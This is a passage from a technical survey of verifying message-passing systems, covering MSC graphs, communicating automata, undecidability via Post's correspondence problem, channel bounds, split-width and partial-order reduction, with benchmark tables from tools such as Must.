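Designers may prefer to draw an MSC graph, which describes the whole interaction at once. If every small chart in the graph is complete, checking whether the graph has an execution is easy, since any path to a final node gives one. But complete charts cannot describe some common protocols. Ramanujam's example is the alternating bit protocol, a standard method for resending lost messages. It requires incomplete charts, in which a send in one chart can match a receive in a later one. A path then describes an execution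 only if every send and receive along it is matched.

Bollig and colleagues proved in 2025 that no algorithm can decide whether one of these graphs has any execution. The result holds even for "loop-connected" graphs, in which the events on any loop form a single connected piece. This condition excludes graphs that force the same number of messages to be exchanged within each of two groups of processes that never communicate with each other.

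One of their proofs uses Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Each tile has one string on top and another below, and the task is to find a sequence of tiles, with repetition allowed, whose top strings join to form the same string as the bottom ones. For example, if tile 1 has "a" above "ab" and tile 2 has "ba" above "a", then the sequence 1, 2 is a solution because both rows read "aba".

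The corresponding graph has three processes, p, q and r, and four stages:

1. p sends the same sequence of tile numbers to q and to r.
2. q answers each number with the letters on top of that tile.
3. r answers each number with the letters on the bottom.
4. p receives the answers in pairs, one letter from q and the same letter from r.

If the two rows differ, p cannot receive all the messages in matching pairs, so the graph has an execution exactly if the puzzle has a solution. Every loop in the graph repeats a single chart, and all the events in each chart belong to one process. With more complicated loops, two processes are enough for undecidability, by the Turing-machine simulation above. Whether two are also enough with these simple loops is still open.

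Bollig and colleagues also consider graphs with only one kind of message. The contents then carry no information, but the number of waiting messages still does. Their graph simulates a machine with two counters, using one channel for each counter. Such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can. A lone send adds one to a counter, and a lone receive subtracts one. To test for zero, the graph uses a chart in which a message is both sent and received. With first-in-first-out delivery, this chart can be executed only if the channel was empty beforehand. The graph has four processes and is not loop-connected.

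Comparing two MSC graphs is undecidable even if all their charts are complete. Katoen (2020), in *Theoretical Foundations of the UML*, also uses Post's problem to show that no algorithm can decide whether two graphs share an execution. A team that draws one graph of intended behaviour and another of forbidden behaviour therefore has no general method for checking that the two have no execution in common.

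### From formulas to automata

Even when channels are unbounded, an algorithm can construct an equivalent CFM from any PDL formula. The same is true of first-order logic with "happened before" and of existential MSO, whose formulas have the form ∃X₁ … ∃Xₙ φ with φ first-order.

Existential MSO is in fact exactly as expressive as CFMs. To describe a CFM by a formula, one uses a set variable for each transition, containing the events at which a process takes that transition. The first-order part then checks that neighbouring events fit together and that the processes end in accepting states. The opposite direction is much harder. In an earlier step, Bollig, Fortin and Gastin (2017), in *Communicating Finite-State Machines and Two-Variable Logic*, proved it for formulas whose first-order part has only two variables, which already covers mutual exclusion:

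¬∃x ∃y (edit(x) ∧ edit(y) ∧ x ∥ y)

Here x ∥ y means x and y are independent. If "edit" marks changes to a shared file, the formula requires the causal order to determine which of any two changes came first. The main difficulty was constructing a CFM that marks exactly the events independent of some event of a given type. In 2018 Bollig and colleagues removed the limit on the number of variables.

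For PDL, one constructs a CFM that labels every event with the truth value of each part of the formula. For example, ⟨msg⟩α holds at a send if α holds at the matching receive. The receive has not happened yet, so the sender guesses whether α will hold there and includes the guess in the message. The receiver checks the guess, and the run fails if it was wrong. Negation is easy at this level because it only swaps the labels "true" and "false".

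The size of the CFM for a formula depends on the logic. For PDL, it is exponential in the size of the formula and in the number of processes. For first-order logic, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it, even with a single process.

These CFMs accept the right executions, but a run with a wrong guess may get stuck, and a real agent cannot go back and guess again. Bollig and colleagues (2025) note that the CFMs they obtain are inherently nondeterministic and that deadlock-free implementations require additional constraints. The translation therefore proves that finite-state processes with extra message contents can realise a specification, but an engineer could not necessarily deploy the result.

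### Why this does not give a decision procedure

For ordinary finite automata, translating formulas into automata gives a method for model checking. One translates the negation of the requirement, combines the resulting automaton with the system, and searches for an execution that the combination accepts, since any such execution violates the requirement. The first two steps also work for CFMs when the requirement is written in PDL or first-order logic. But the last step requires deciding whether a CFM accepts any execution. This is undecidable, as the Turing-machine simulation shows when a final phase is added to empty the channels.

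In 2025, Bollig and colleagues gave an algorithm that turns every loop-connected MSC graph into an equivalent CFM, even if the graph lets two processes each send any number of messages before receiving any. But no algorithm can decide for every loop-connected graph whether it has an execution. One can therefore generate a program for every process without being able to find out whether the programs can ever complete a run together.

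Even the first step can fail with existential MSO, because the negation of a formula may have no equivalent in the logic. Similarly, some CFMs have no complement, meaning that no CFM accepts exactly the MSCs they reject. Fortin (2025), in *High-Level Message Sequence Charts*, a talk with the same title as the paper, attributes this theorem to Bollig and Leucker and explains its connection to logic. "And" corresponds to running two CFMs side by side, "or" to choosing between them, and "there is a set X" to guessing which events belong to X. If every CFM had a complement, one could also handle "not" and translate all of MSO step by step. But no CFM is equivalent to the MSO formula that requires two grids to be equal, so some CFM must lack a complement.

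The usual method for complementing a finite automaton tracks all the states the automaton could be in after the events so far, and accepts if none of them is accepting at the end. This is harder for a CFM because the guesses of different processes depend on each other through the messages in transit. The complement would have to store which combinations of guesses are still possible, and finite memory may not be enough when the number of messages in transit is unbounded. With a universal or an existential channel bound, however, CFMs can express all of MSO, and every CFM has a complement within the bounded executions.

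## Why one linearisation per execution can be enough

The undecidability proofs depend on channels that can hold any number of messages. In many systems, the agents could always receive messages soon enough to keep only a few waiting in the channels, even if nothing forces them to. For such systems, the choice between partial orders and linearisations can determine whether a checking algorithm exists.

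All linearisations of an execution represent the same MSC, so a formula on the causal order is true of all of them or of none. An algorithm therefore needs to examine only one linearisation of each execution, and it can pick a convenient one. Genest, Kuske and Muscholl (2007), in *On communicating automata with bounded channels*, call a set of linearisations representative if it contains at least one linearisation of every execution in question. If a finite automaton accepts such a set, model checking takes three steps:

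1. Build the finite automaton for the representatives.
2. Translate the negation of the formula into a second automaton, which accepts a representative exactly if its MSC violates the formula.
3. Search for a sequence that both automata accept.

Any sequence found in step 3 is a counterexample. If there is none, every representative satisfies the formula, so every execution does too. This last step only requires searching a finite graph here, but no algorithm can perform it for CFMs with unbounded channels.

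The argument also covers LTL formulas, but only those closed under reordering. For example, if a and b are independent and the chosen representative is ab, the formula ¬b U a passes even though ba violates it.

### A loop over two independent messages

In one example, an MSC graph has a single node that can repeat any number of times. In each pass, p1 sends a message to p2, with send event s and receive event r, and p3 sends a message to p4, with send event s′ and receive event r′. The graph joins successive passes process by process, so p1 can start its next pass before p2 has finished the previous one.

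With n passes, each pair can order its own events in (2n)!/(n!·(n+1)!) ways, and there are (4n)!/((2n)!)² ways to merge the two pairs' sequences. This gives 6 linearisations for one pass, 280 for two, 23,100 for three and 325,909,584 for five.

No finite automaton accepts exactly these linearisations for all n, for two separate reasons. First, p1 may send n messages before p2 receives any, and the automaton must then remember n to check that n receives follow. Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis (2002), in *Realizability and Verification of MSC Graphs*, compare this to checking that brackets match. Second, both pairs must exchange the same number of messages. Even if every message is received as soon as it is sent, the first pair may finish all its n messages before the second pair starts, so the automaton must again remember n.

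The set (s r s′ r′)* is a regular set of representatives. It contains one sequence for each n, and an automaton with four states in a cycle accepts it.

Suppose the requirement is that p3 can never influence p2. In PDL this is

A ( p2 → ¬⟨(proc + msg)*⟩⁻¹ p3 )

where p2 and p3 stand for any event of those processes. In the representative s r s′ r′ s r s′ r′, p3's first send comes before p2's second receive, so an automaton that compared positions would report a violation. The automaton for the causal formula instead keeps one bit for each process, which records whether an event of p3 is in that process's past, and one bit for each waiting message. A send copies the sender's bit into the message, and a receive sets the receiver's bit to 1 if the message's bit is 1. After the first pass the bits are 1 for p3 and p4 and 0 for p1 and p2, and further passes change nothing. The requirement therefore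 holds for every n.

Six bits are enough for the automaton, four for the processes and two for the channels, because no channel holds more than one message at a time in these representative linearisations. If the automaton had to read all linearisations, it would need a bit for every waiting message, and any number of messages could be waiting.

Bollig and colleagues use the same idea for every MSC graph whose charts are complete. They choose one linearisation of the chart at each node and join these sequences along the paths of the graph. The resulting automaton accepts at least one linearisation of every execution, and its size is linear in the size of the graph.

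### Why specifications on sequences are harder

Suppose the specification is a finite automaton that accepts "bad" sequences, and we want to know whether any execution has a bad linearisation. Alur and Yannakakis proved in 1999 that no algorithm can answer this for all MSC graphs.

A variant of the loop shows why. Take an instance of Post's correspondence problem, and give the graph one node for each tile, with edges from every node to every node. At a tile's node, p1 sends the letters on the top of the tile to p2, one per message, and p3 sends the letters on the bottom to p4. A path through the graph chooses a sequence of tiles. Let the bad sequences be those in which

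- p1 sends a letter and p2 receives it,
- p3 then sends the same letter and p4 receives it,
- and this pattern repeats until the end.

A finite automaton can recognise the pattern because it has to store only one letter at a time. An execution has a linearisation with this pattern exactly if the top row of its tiles equals the bottom row. With the earlier tiles, "a" above "ab" and "ba" above "a", the path 1, 2 produces "aba" in both channels, so one of its linearisations is bad. An algorithm for checking such specifications would therefore solve Post's problem.

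The specification is this powerful because it can single out the one interleaving in which two unrelated conversations line up letter by letter. A formula on the causal order cannot do this, because every event of p1 and p2 is independent of every event of p3 and p4.

In *Beyond Message Sequence Graphs*, Madhusudan and Meenakshi (2001) proved that model checking MSC graphs is decidable even for MSO formulas on the causal order. *Comparing Channel Restrictions of Communicating State Machines* (Stutz and Zufferey, 2022) lists this result alongside the result that LTL model checking is undecidable on MSC graphs. The two results are compatible because the LTL formulas are about sequences and the MSO formulas are about partial orders. Neither language therefore contains the other, although MSO is the more expressive logic when both are about sequences.

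The two theorems hold under the following conditions.

| | Alur and Yannakakis (1999) | Madhusudan and Meenakshi (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Automaton on sequences | MSO on the causal order |
| Charts in the graph | Complete | May be incomplete |
| Condition on the graph | None | Safe: every path to a final node describes an execution |
| Result | Undecidable | Decidable |

Without the safety condition, even the existence of an execution is undecidable. Graphs whose charts are all complete are automatically safe.

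The negative result is also conditional, because it assumes that each process moves on to its next chart independently. The problem is decidable if all processes must finish one chart before any starts the next, or if the graph is "bounded" as Alur and colleagues define it. Their definition gives each cycle of the graph a set of arrows, with an arrow from process p to process q if p sends q a message somewhere in the cycle. The graph is bounded if, in every cycle, each active process can be reached from every other active process by following these arrows. The linearisations of a bounded graph form a regular set, and checking an LTL formula on all of them is PSPACE-complete. Testing whether a graph is bounded takes time linear in its size but exponential in the number of processes.

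The loop over two messages is not bounded, because its only arrows are p1 → p2 and p3 → p4. Acknowledgements from p2 to p1 and from p4 to p3 would limit the number of waiting messages but would not connect the two pairs, so the linearisations would still not be regular. If p2 instead sent a message to p3 and p4 sent one to p1, the arrows would form a ring and the graph would be bounded.

Partial orders therefore help most when agents work independently or communicate in one direction, for example when several workers stream results to separate recipients. If every loop of a protocol connects all its participants, both kinds of specification are decidable.

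### Universal and existential channel bounds

A linearisation respects the bound B if, at every point in the sequence, each channel holds at most B messages. An execution has universal bound B if all its linearisations respect B, and existential bound B if at least one does. A system has universal or existential bound B if all its executions have that bound.

Suppose a producer sends items to a consumer that never replies. In the linearisation s r s r s r …, where s is a send and r is a receive, the channel never holds more than one item, so the system has existential bound 1. But the producer may also send all n items before the consumer receives any, and then the channel must hold n items. Since n can be any number, the system has no universal bound. Genest and colleagues mention the USB protocol as a practical example of such one-way communication. If the producer had to wait for an acknowledgement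 after each item, the universal bound would be 1.

Some executions need a larger existential bound. Suppose agents p and q each send two messages to the other before reading anything. Whichever agent reads first has already sent both its messages, and the other agent has read neither of them, so the channel from the first reader to the other agent holds two messages at that moment.

To test whether a single MSC has existential bound B, add an edge from each receive to the Bth send after the matching send on the same channel, because that later send must wait until the receive has made room. The MSC has the bound exactly if these edges create no cycle. For p and q with B = 1, p's second send must wait for q's first receive, which comes after q's second send. But q's second send must wait for p's first receive, which comes after p's second send. This is a cycle, so the bound 1 is too small.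 With B = 2 the test adds no edges, so the bound 2 is enough.

Genest and colleagues also describe a greedy method for finding a linearisation with the smallest possible bound. The method performs a receive whenever one is possible, and otherwise sends on the channel with the fewest messages.

A tool that explores only sequences with at most one waiting message per channel covers every execution of the producer and consumer, so its check is complete for formulas on the causal order. It is not complete for LTL, because the formula G(send → X receive) holds on every sequence the tool explores but fails on s s r r.

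Every MSC graph with complete charts has an existential bound. The channels are empty after each chart, so the largest of the charts' individual bounds holds for the whole graph. Stutz and Zufferey also show that every protocol described by multiparty session types, as a structured series of single messages, has existential bound 1.

The method also requires an existential bound. Suppose a finite automaton accepts a set of representatives. If it reached the same state with two different numbers of messages waiting in a channel, and could still accept from that state, the same continuation would have to empty the channel in both cases, which is impossible. Each state that can lead to acceptance therefore fixes the number of waiting messages, so finitely many states allow only finitely many numbers.

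### Bounded automata, and graphs that no automata implement

For a CFM with existential bound B, all sequences that respect B can serve as representatives. An automaton that stores the local states and channel contents accepts these sequences. To check a PDL formula, one converts its negation into a CFM and runs that CFM alongside the system, ignoring every step that would put more than B messages into a channel. For MSO, one can recover the causal order from a sequence by numbering messages modulo B.

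According to a theorem in the survey by Genest and colleagues, three statements are equivalent for any set of MSCs with existential bound B:

- A finite automaton accepts exactly its linearisations that respect B.
- A CFM accepts exactly this set of MSCs.
- An MSO formula on the causal order defines the set.

The loop over two messages has none of these properties. In some of its linearisations that respect the bound 1, the first pair exchanges n messages before the second pair exchanges n, and a finite automaton cannot check that the two numbers are equal. No CFM implements the loop exactly, since neither pair can find out how many messages the other has exchanged. The loop can still be checked against MSO formulas, because the check requires only one linearisation per execution.

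Programs can therefore violate a requirement that such a graph satisfies. The graph here satisfies "if p2 receives two messages, so does p4". But if an implementation allows both one pass and two passes, p1 and p2 can behave as in the execution with two passes while p3 and p4 behave as in the execution with one. The requirement then fails, although each process behaves as in some permitted execution. Alur and colleagues proved that checking a graph together with all such implied executions is undecidable, even for bounded graphs and simple local requirements that do not distinguish between linearisations. A team therefore needs separate evidence that its programs produce only the executions in the graph.

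The theorem also explains why an MSC graph can be a difficult specification. A graph can express "both pairs exchange the same number of messages", which no MSO formula can. So the decidability of MSO does not contradict the result that no algorithm can decide whether two graphs share an execution. *Message sequence graphs and decision problems on Mazurkiewicz traces* (1999) considers two problems about the correctness and consistency of designs based on MSC graphs. Both are undecidable in general and EXPSPACE-complete (solvable with exponential memory, but not with much less) under a connectivity condition.

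Another drawback of existential bounds is that deterministic CFMs can no longer implement every MSO formula, as they can with a universal bound. In a counterexample by Genest and colleagues, process 0 sends messages alternately to processes 1 and 2. The recipient of each message then forwards one or two messages, and processes 1 and 2 must make the same sequence of choices. A nondeterministic process 0 can choose "one" or "two" and include the choice in both messages. In a deterministic CFM, the state and the channel determine the content of each message. Process 0 receives nothing, so its messages have the same contents in every execution and cannot convey which sequence to follow.

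### What the check costs

The table gives the main complexity results. The results for LTL on bounded graphs come from Alur and colleagues, those for PDL from Bollig and colleagues, and those for split-width (explained in the next subsection) from Gastin and Aiswarya.

| Specification | System | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| LTL on sequences | Any MSC graph | Undecidable |
| LTL on sequences | Bounded MSC graph | PSPACE-complete |
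| PDL on the causal order | Any MSC graph with complete charts | PSPACE-complete |
| PDL on the causal order | CFM, executions with existential bound B | PSPACE-complete |
| MSO on the causal order | Either of the last two | Decidable, non-elementary |
| Reachability of a state | Split-width at most k | EXPTIME-complete; polynomial time if k is fixed |
| Temporal logic or PDL | Split-width at most k | EXPTIME-complete |
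| PDL with intersection of paths | Split-width at most k | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| MSO | Split-width at most k | Decidable, non-elementary |

PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial space. In this classification, checking PDL on bounded executions is no harder than checking LTL on an ordinary finite-state system. However, the result for CFMs measures input size by the value of B, not by its number of digits, so a bound of a million counts as a very large input.

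The algorithm needs little memory because it stores only a few configurations at a time. Suppose six agents have 1,000 local states each, 30 channels in total and 64 kinds of message, including anything the formula's CFM adds. With B = 2, a configuration takes about 430 bits: 360 for the channels, 60 for the local states and the rest for bookkeeping. But there can be up to 2⁴³⁰ configurations, so the time required may still be impractical.

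"Non-elementary" means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time as formulas grow. Each alternation between "for all" and "there exists" can add another exponential. This worst case is a good reason to use PDL when it can express the requirement, although some MSO formulas may still be practical to check.

PDL with intersection lies between the two. It can require two different paths to lead to the same event. Bollig and colleagues knew in 2010 that checking it on bounded executions was decidable by translation into MSO, and asked whether the non-elementary complexity of this approach could be avoided. It can, because the split-width results give a double-exponential algorithm.

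### Tree-width and split-width

A channel bound is one of several restrictions that make MSO decidable. Many of them bound tree-width, which measures how closely a graph resembles a tree. If the tree-width is small, one can keep cutting the graph into smaller pieces with only a few nodes on each cut. An automaton can then process the pieces in tree order, and it needs to store information only about the nodes on the cuts.

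A chain of events has tree-width 1, while an n × n grid has tree-width n. Unless their channels are bounded, two processes can produce executions that encode arbitrarily large grids, like those in the proof that some MSO formulas have no equivalent CFM.

Gastin and Aiswarya give a general theorem that MSO is decidable over a class of graphs exactly if the class has bounded tree-width, provided that MSO can define the class and every node has a limited number of edges. They use a related measure, split-width, that is easier to apply to message-passing systems. One decomposes an MSC by cutting links between consecutive events of a process until the MSC falls into separate pieces, then doing the same to the pieces until each is a single event or a single message with its send and receive. The split-width is the smallest k for which one can do this without any piece ever having more than k open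 cuts.

For the producer and consumer, cutting the link after the first send and the link after the first receive separates the first message from the rest. The same step can be repeated for the remaining messages, so two open cuts are enough, however many messages there are. In general, if some linearisation never has more than m messages waiting in total, the split-width is at most m + 1. A split-width of k implies a tree-width of at most 2(k + P) − 1, where P is the number of processes.

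Split-width also applies to systems whose agents have stacks, for instance to track nested procedure calls, which partly explains the higher computational complexity in the table. Di Giusto and colleagues extended the approach by expressing the delivery rules of all seven of their communication models in MSO, so one can check executions under mailbox delivery by adding the mailbox rule to the formula.

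### Finding out whether a system is bounded

For an MSC graph, the charts supply the bound, but for a CFM somebody has to find it. Genest and colleagues obtained the same answers for universal and existential bounds:

| System | B is known | B is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Any CFM | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Deadlock-free CFM | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

Here, a CFM is deadlock-free if processes may stop in any state and can always reach a point at which all channels are empty.

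For an arbitrary CFM and a known B, the proof takes a CFM that simulates a Turing machine and adds two processes that each send the other B + 1 messages before reading any. If the Turing machine halts, some complete execution exceeds the bound. If it never halts, there are no complete executions, so the bound holds trivially. When B is unknown, the simulation alone is enough, because the channels store the tape and so have a bound if and only if the machine uses a limited amount of tape.

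For a deadlock-free CFM and a known B, a search that allows up to B + 1 messages in each channel can test for a universal bound. Each event adds at most one message, so the first violation leaves exactly B + 1 messages in some channel, and the search will find it. The test for an existential bound is more complicated because the beginning of an execution can need more channel space than the complete execution. If the producer has sent ten items and the consumer has received none, every linearisation of the events so far leaves ten items in the channel. The algorithm therefore ignores sends whose messages have not yet been received and finds the greedy linearisation of the remaining events.

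The answers also depend on which executions count. Genest and colleagues count only complete executions, which end in a final state with empty channels. They note that if all partial runs counted, one could decide whether any given CFM has a given universal bound. Di Giusto and colleagues allow MSCs to end with messages in transit. They list as decidable, in six communication models including first-in-first-out channels and mailboxes, whether a system has a given universal bound and whether it has a given existential bound.

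If nobody has established a bound, a check up to B covers only some executions. Suppose two agents are revising a plan, and each may send up to three proposals before reading the other's. A fault occurs only if both send all three before reading any. That execution needs room for three unread messages from each agent, so a check with B = 2 would miss the fault.

Genest and colleagues defend existential bounds by arguing that real protocols must work with limited channels, and that a sender can wait when a channel is full. This is reasonable for the producer, because the consumer will eventually make room. But if each of the two agents has a channel that holds only two proposals, and each tries to send a third before it reads, both will wait forever. A model of the real system then has to include channel capacity, because it changes what the system can do.

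All these results also assume a fixed number of processes, whereas an orchestrating agent may start new agents as it works. Leucker, Madhusudan and Mukhopadhyay (2002), in *Dynamic Message Sequence Charts*, describe a formalism that allows an unbounded number of processes and includes ordinary MSC graphs. They prove that model checking it against a suitable version of MSO is still decidable.

### Tools

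There are far fewer tools than theorems. Alur and colleagues mention uBET and MESA as tools for analysing message sequence charts. Analyses of such charts can detect race conditions and choices that different processes might make inconsistently.

In *Checking partial-order properties of vector addition systems with states*, Avellaneda and Morin built a prototype that checks MSO formulas on partial orders. Its input is a Petri net, a model in which transitions consume and produce tokens, extended with control states. The net represents a message in transit as a token. The program TINA computes how many tokens can be present at once, and MONA, which decides MSO formulas on sequences, performs the remaining computation.

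Avellaneda and Morin's method does not require first-in-first-out channels, so a single sequence may fit several partial orders. They therefore give each available token in a place a different colour and record which colour each transition consumes. The formula they pass to MONA is satisfiable exactly if some run of the system, with some colouring, violates the requirement.

The prototype was tried on a small cryptographic protocol in which a client requests tickets from a trusted third party and uses them to submit jobs to a server. An intruder can request tickets in the client's name and intercept tickets. The prototype confirmed that the server never accepts a job from the intruder if nobody can use a ticket without the client's private key. It also found a short counterexample to the claim that, under the same assumption, the client uses only tickets it has requested.

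Model checkers for sequences can also check some causal requirements if the modeller adds the necessary information to the state. In the loop over two messages, the six bits could be ordinary variables in a SPIN model, and the requirement would be that p2's bit always stays 0. This LTL formula is closed under reordering because the bit's value depends only on the causal past. However, the modeller has to write the rules for updating the bits by hand, and a mistake in them could hide a violation.

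## Sequence specifications checked on fewer interleavings

A model checker can also keep an LTL specification and skip interleavings that cannot affect the verdict, a technique called partial-order reduction. It uses the independence of events only to save work, so the specification still refers to positions in a sequence and users don't have to learn a new logic. It even works for many formulas whose truth can change when independent events are reordered.

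An action is a kind of step that a process can take, and it is enabled in a global state if it can happen next. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid*, Laurent, Jéron and Quinson (2025) call two actions independent if neither can enable or disable the other and taking them in either order leads to the same state. In the planner example, p2 (sending Y its task) and x1 (X's receipt of its own task) are independent, but p1 and x1 are not, because X cannot receive a task before the planner has sent it.

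### Choosing a subset of actions

An ordinary model checker tries every enabled action in every state it reaches. Partial-order reduction tries only some of them. Neele, Valmari and Willemse (2021), in *A Detailed Account of The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction*, set out conditions for choosing the subset. An action is "visible" if it may change the truth value of a basic proposition in the formula. Slightly simplified, the conditions are:

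1. If a sequence of actions outside the subset can lead to an action in the subset, that action could also come first, with the same final state.
2. If anything is enabled, the subset contains an action that stays enabled whatever the actions outside the subset do.
3. If the subset contains an enabled visible action, it contains all visible actions.
4. If an invisible action is enabled, the subset contains an invisible action that meets condition 2.
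5. On every cycle of the reduced state graph, each visible action belongs to the subset of at least one state.

A subset may contain actions that are not yet enabled. The model checker cannot perform them, but condition 1 then usually requires the subset to also include the actions that could enable them.

The first two conditions are enough to find every deadlock. In the planner example, p2 and x1 are enabled after p1. The subset {x1} is sufficient, because nothing else can disable x1 and x1 can move ahead of any action of the planner or Y. After x1, {x2} is sufficient for the same reason. The search follows the single sequence p1 x1 x2 p2 y1 y2 and visits 7 of the 13 global states.

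In the formula ¬y1 U x1, x1 means "X has its task" and y1 means "Y has its task". The visible actions are X and Y receiving their tasks.

- After p1, the subset {x1} is no longer allowed. Condition 3 would add y1, and condition 1 would then add p2, which enables y1. But {p2} is allowed, since p2 is invisible and nothing can disable it.
- After p2, the enabled actions are x1 and y1. Both are visible, so the search must try both.
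- After x1, the subset {x2} is enough, and y1 and y2 follow. After y1, the subset {y2} is enough, and x1 and x2 follow.

The search therefore explores two of the ten sequences:

```
p1 p2 x1 x2 y1 y2      satisfies the formula
p1 p2 y1 y2 x1 x2      violates it
```

A single representative would not have been enough, because this formula is not closed under reordering.

Condition 5 matters only if the system can return to an earlier state. Suppose X, after replying, can repeatedly check an empty inbox. This action is invisible, always enabled and independent of everything Y does, so it meets the first four conditions by itself. After p1 p2 x1 x2, the search could choose only the inbox check, return to the same state and stop. It would never explore y1, and the false claim "Y never receives its task" would pass. Condition 5 requires the subset to include y1 somewhere on that loop. Tools usually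 enforce this by searching depth-first and adding all visible actions when a step closes a cycle.

### Which formulas the reduction preserves

If all five conditions hold, the reduced system should satisfy the same LTL formulas without "next" as the full system. Formulas with "next" are excluded because the reduction moves invisible steps around. For example, X has its task after two steps in p1 x1 x2 p2 y1 y2, but in neither of the two sequences explored above. The formula "X does not have its task after two steps" would therefore pass on the reduced system although the full system violates it. *LTL under reductions with weaker conditions than stutter-invariance* (2021) describes the whole family of methods as limited to formulas that are insensitive to repeated states.

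Reductions also become smaller as the formula refers to more events:

| Visible events | Sequences explored | Global states visited |
|---|---|---|
| None (search for deadlocks) | 1 | 7 |
| x1, y1 | 2 | 10 |
| x1, x2, y1, y2 | 6 | 11 |
| All six | 10 | 13 |

Suppose ten agents each perform one visible event, and all ten events are independent. Condition 3 forces the search to try every order. A tool that stores states visits 1,024 of them, while a tool that runs each sequence separately needs 3,628,800 runs. A requirement that covers every agent's actions can therefore remove most of the benefit of checking fewer interleavings.

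The correctness proofs are easy to get wrong. Neele and colleagues found that a theorem from 1992, on which several later results relied, was false. Its proof showed that the reduction preserved the order of visible actions, but LTL depends on the labels of states, and in some systems runs with the same order of visible actions can have different sequences of state labels. Slightly strengthening one condition repairs the theorem. Neele and colleagues concluded that existing tools were probably safe because all of them compute a cautious approximation.

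Such approximations are unavoidable in practice, because even testing whether a single action is a sufficient subset for finding deadlocks is PSPACE-hard for a simple class of Petri nets. Tools use quick rules that may reject a good subset but never accept a bad one, and they can always fall back on trying every action.

### Reduction while the program runs

The method above chooses a subset before exploring further. Dynamic partial-order reduction instead runs the program, looks for pairs of steps whose order mattered, and reverses them in later runs. Laurent and colleagues illustrate it with three processes. P1 and P2 each send a message to P3, which first accepts a message from any process and then waits for one from P2.

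1. The tool runs P1's send first. P3 accepts P1's message, then P2's, and finishes.
2. The tool finds a race between the two sends. They go to the same recipient, so their order can affect which message P3 accepts first.
3. The tool returns to the state before the first send and runs P2's send first. P3 uses P2's message for its first receive and then waits forever for another.

Two sequences are equivalent in this method if swapping neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. An "optimal" algorithm explores exactly one sequence from each class and never starts a run that turns out to repeat an earlier one. Guaranteeing this can take a lot of computation. *Quasi-Optimal Partial Order Reduction* (2018) proves that, in one approach, finding the alternatives needed for optimal exploration is NP-complete.

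*Model Checking Distributed Protocols in Must* (Enea, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2024) groups executions in a way closer to MSCs. Its tool, Must, checks models written in Rust. It treats two runs as the same if they contain the same events and every receive gets its message from the same send. If the planner receives both replies, for instance, the 34 linearisations reduce to two cases. In a small replicated log with two write requests, each case covers 106 interleavings. Must also leaves unread messages unordered, so when N processes send to one process that reads a single message, it explores N cases rather than N! orders.

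The drawback is that the tool may never explore a particular order of independent events. Suppose T1 and T2 each send a message to T3, and the requirement is that T1 always sends first. This requirement does not hold, but a tool that happens to schedule T1 first can explore every case without finding a violation. Must handles such requirements with an extra process in the model, which T1 and T2 notify before they send. The order of the notifications then becomes part of the execution, so Must explores four cases instead of two. If one send causally precedes the other, their notifications must arrive in that order, or the tool would report violations that cannot occur.

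Enea and colleagues report that this extra process increases the number of executions in a leader election protocol by less than 20%. This holds in their measurements for two nodes, where the increases were 11% and 18%. For three nodes, however, the number of executions rose by 48%, from 8,120,448 to 12,024,374, and the running time roughly doubled to 25 minutes.

### Storing states, and a limit on any algorithm

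Many dynamic tools are stateless, meaning they do not remember the states they have visited. This saves memory, but they may explore the same state many times. In *Revisiting Stateful Partial-Order Reduction* (2024), Herbreteau, Larroze-Jardiné and colleagues study algorithms that store states and build a reduced graph. In one of their models, a tree of 511 logic gates, the reduced graph has 32,801 nodes but more than 1.7 × 10¹⁹ paths.

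They also prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always build a reduced graph whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest possible in time polynomial in the sizes of its input and output. The result applies to systems in which processes can block each other, for example by holding a lock. Agents that wait for messages also block, so their protocols are unlikely to avoid this kind of difficulty altogether, although particular protocols may still be easy.

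Herbreteau and colleagues therefore developed a heuristic algorithm and compared it with full exploration and with persistent sets, an older way of choosing subsets. The table gives node counts for some of the resulting graphs.

| Model | Full exploration | Persistent sets | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher, size 5 | 95,744 | 75,786 | 176 |
| Dining philosophers, 10 | 9,765,624 | 5,706,432 | 145,494 |
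| Token ring, size 7 | 2,892,644 | 2,990,790 | 167,743 |
| Peterson's mutual exclusion, size 5 | 932,573 | 1,435,970 | 1,174,715 |

In the dining philosophers model, where neighbours compete for shared forks, the new algorithm needs about one sixty-seventh of the nodes that full exploration does. On Peterson's protocol, however, it produces a larger graph than full exploration. The graph is larger because both reduction algorithms in the table attach a "sleep set" to each node, a list of actions that the search need not try again, so the same program state can appear several times with different lists. Without sleep sets, the new algorithm's graph for Peterson's protocol had 877,567 nodes, only 6% fewer than full exploration.

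### Benchmarks on message-passing programs

Enea and colleagues tested Must on protocols in which processes communicate only by messages, including two industrial systems. The results for a chain of four servers that copy a log, with three client requests and two server failures, show how much the delivery rules matter:

| Delivery rule | Executions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | 128,591,662 | 18,895 |
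| First-in-first-out for each pair of processes | 980,218 | 129 |
| Causal order | 349,238 | 48 |
| Mailbox | 349,238 | 6,139 |

With first-in-first-out channels, a version of Must that ordered unread messages immediately took 5,962 seconds instead of 129. Mailbox delivery has as few executions as causal delivery, but Must takes over 100 times as long on it because checking whether each candidate execution is possible requires much more work. *The Complexity of Testing Message-Passing Concurrency* (2025) proves hardness results for similar consistency checks on programs with first-in-first-out channels.

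Laurent and colleagues examined how quickly a tool finds a bug when it cannot explore everything. In their three-process program, a depth-first search that starts with P1's send must explore every continuation before it tries P2's send first. They added synchronisation steps to increase the number of continuations, and let their tool jump between unfinished branches at random. Three quarters of these runs were faster than the average for a randomised depth-first search. The advantage was greater in a program with ten dining philosophers and an extra semaphore. Jumping at every step found the deadlock within ten minutes in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 4 of 100 for randomised depth-first search. But the philosophers program uses semaphores rather than messages, and the tool's exhaustive benchmarks don't test message passing either.

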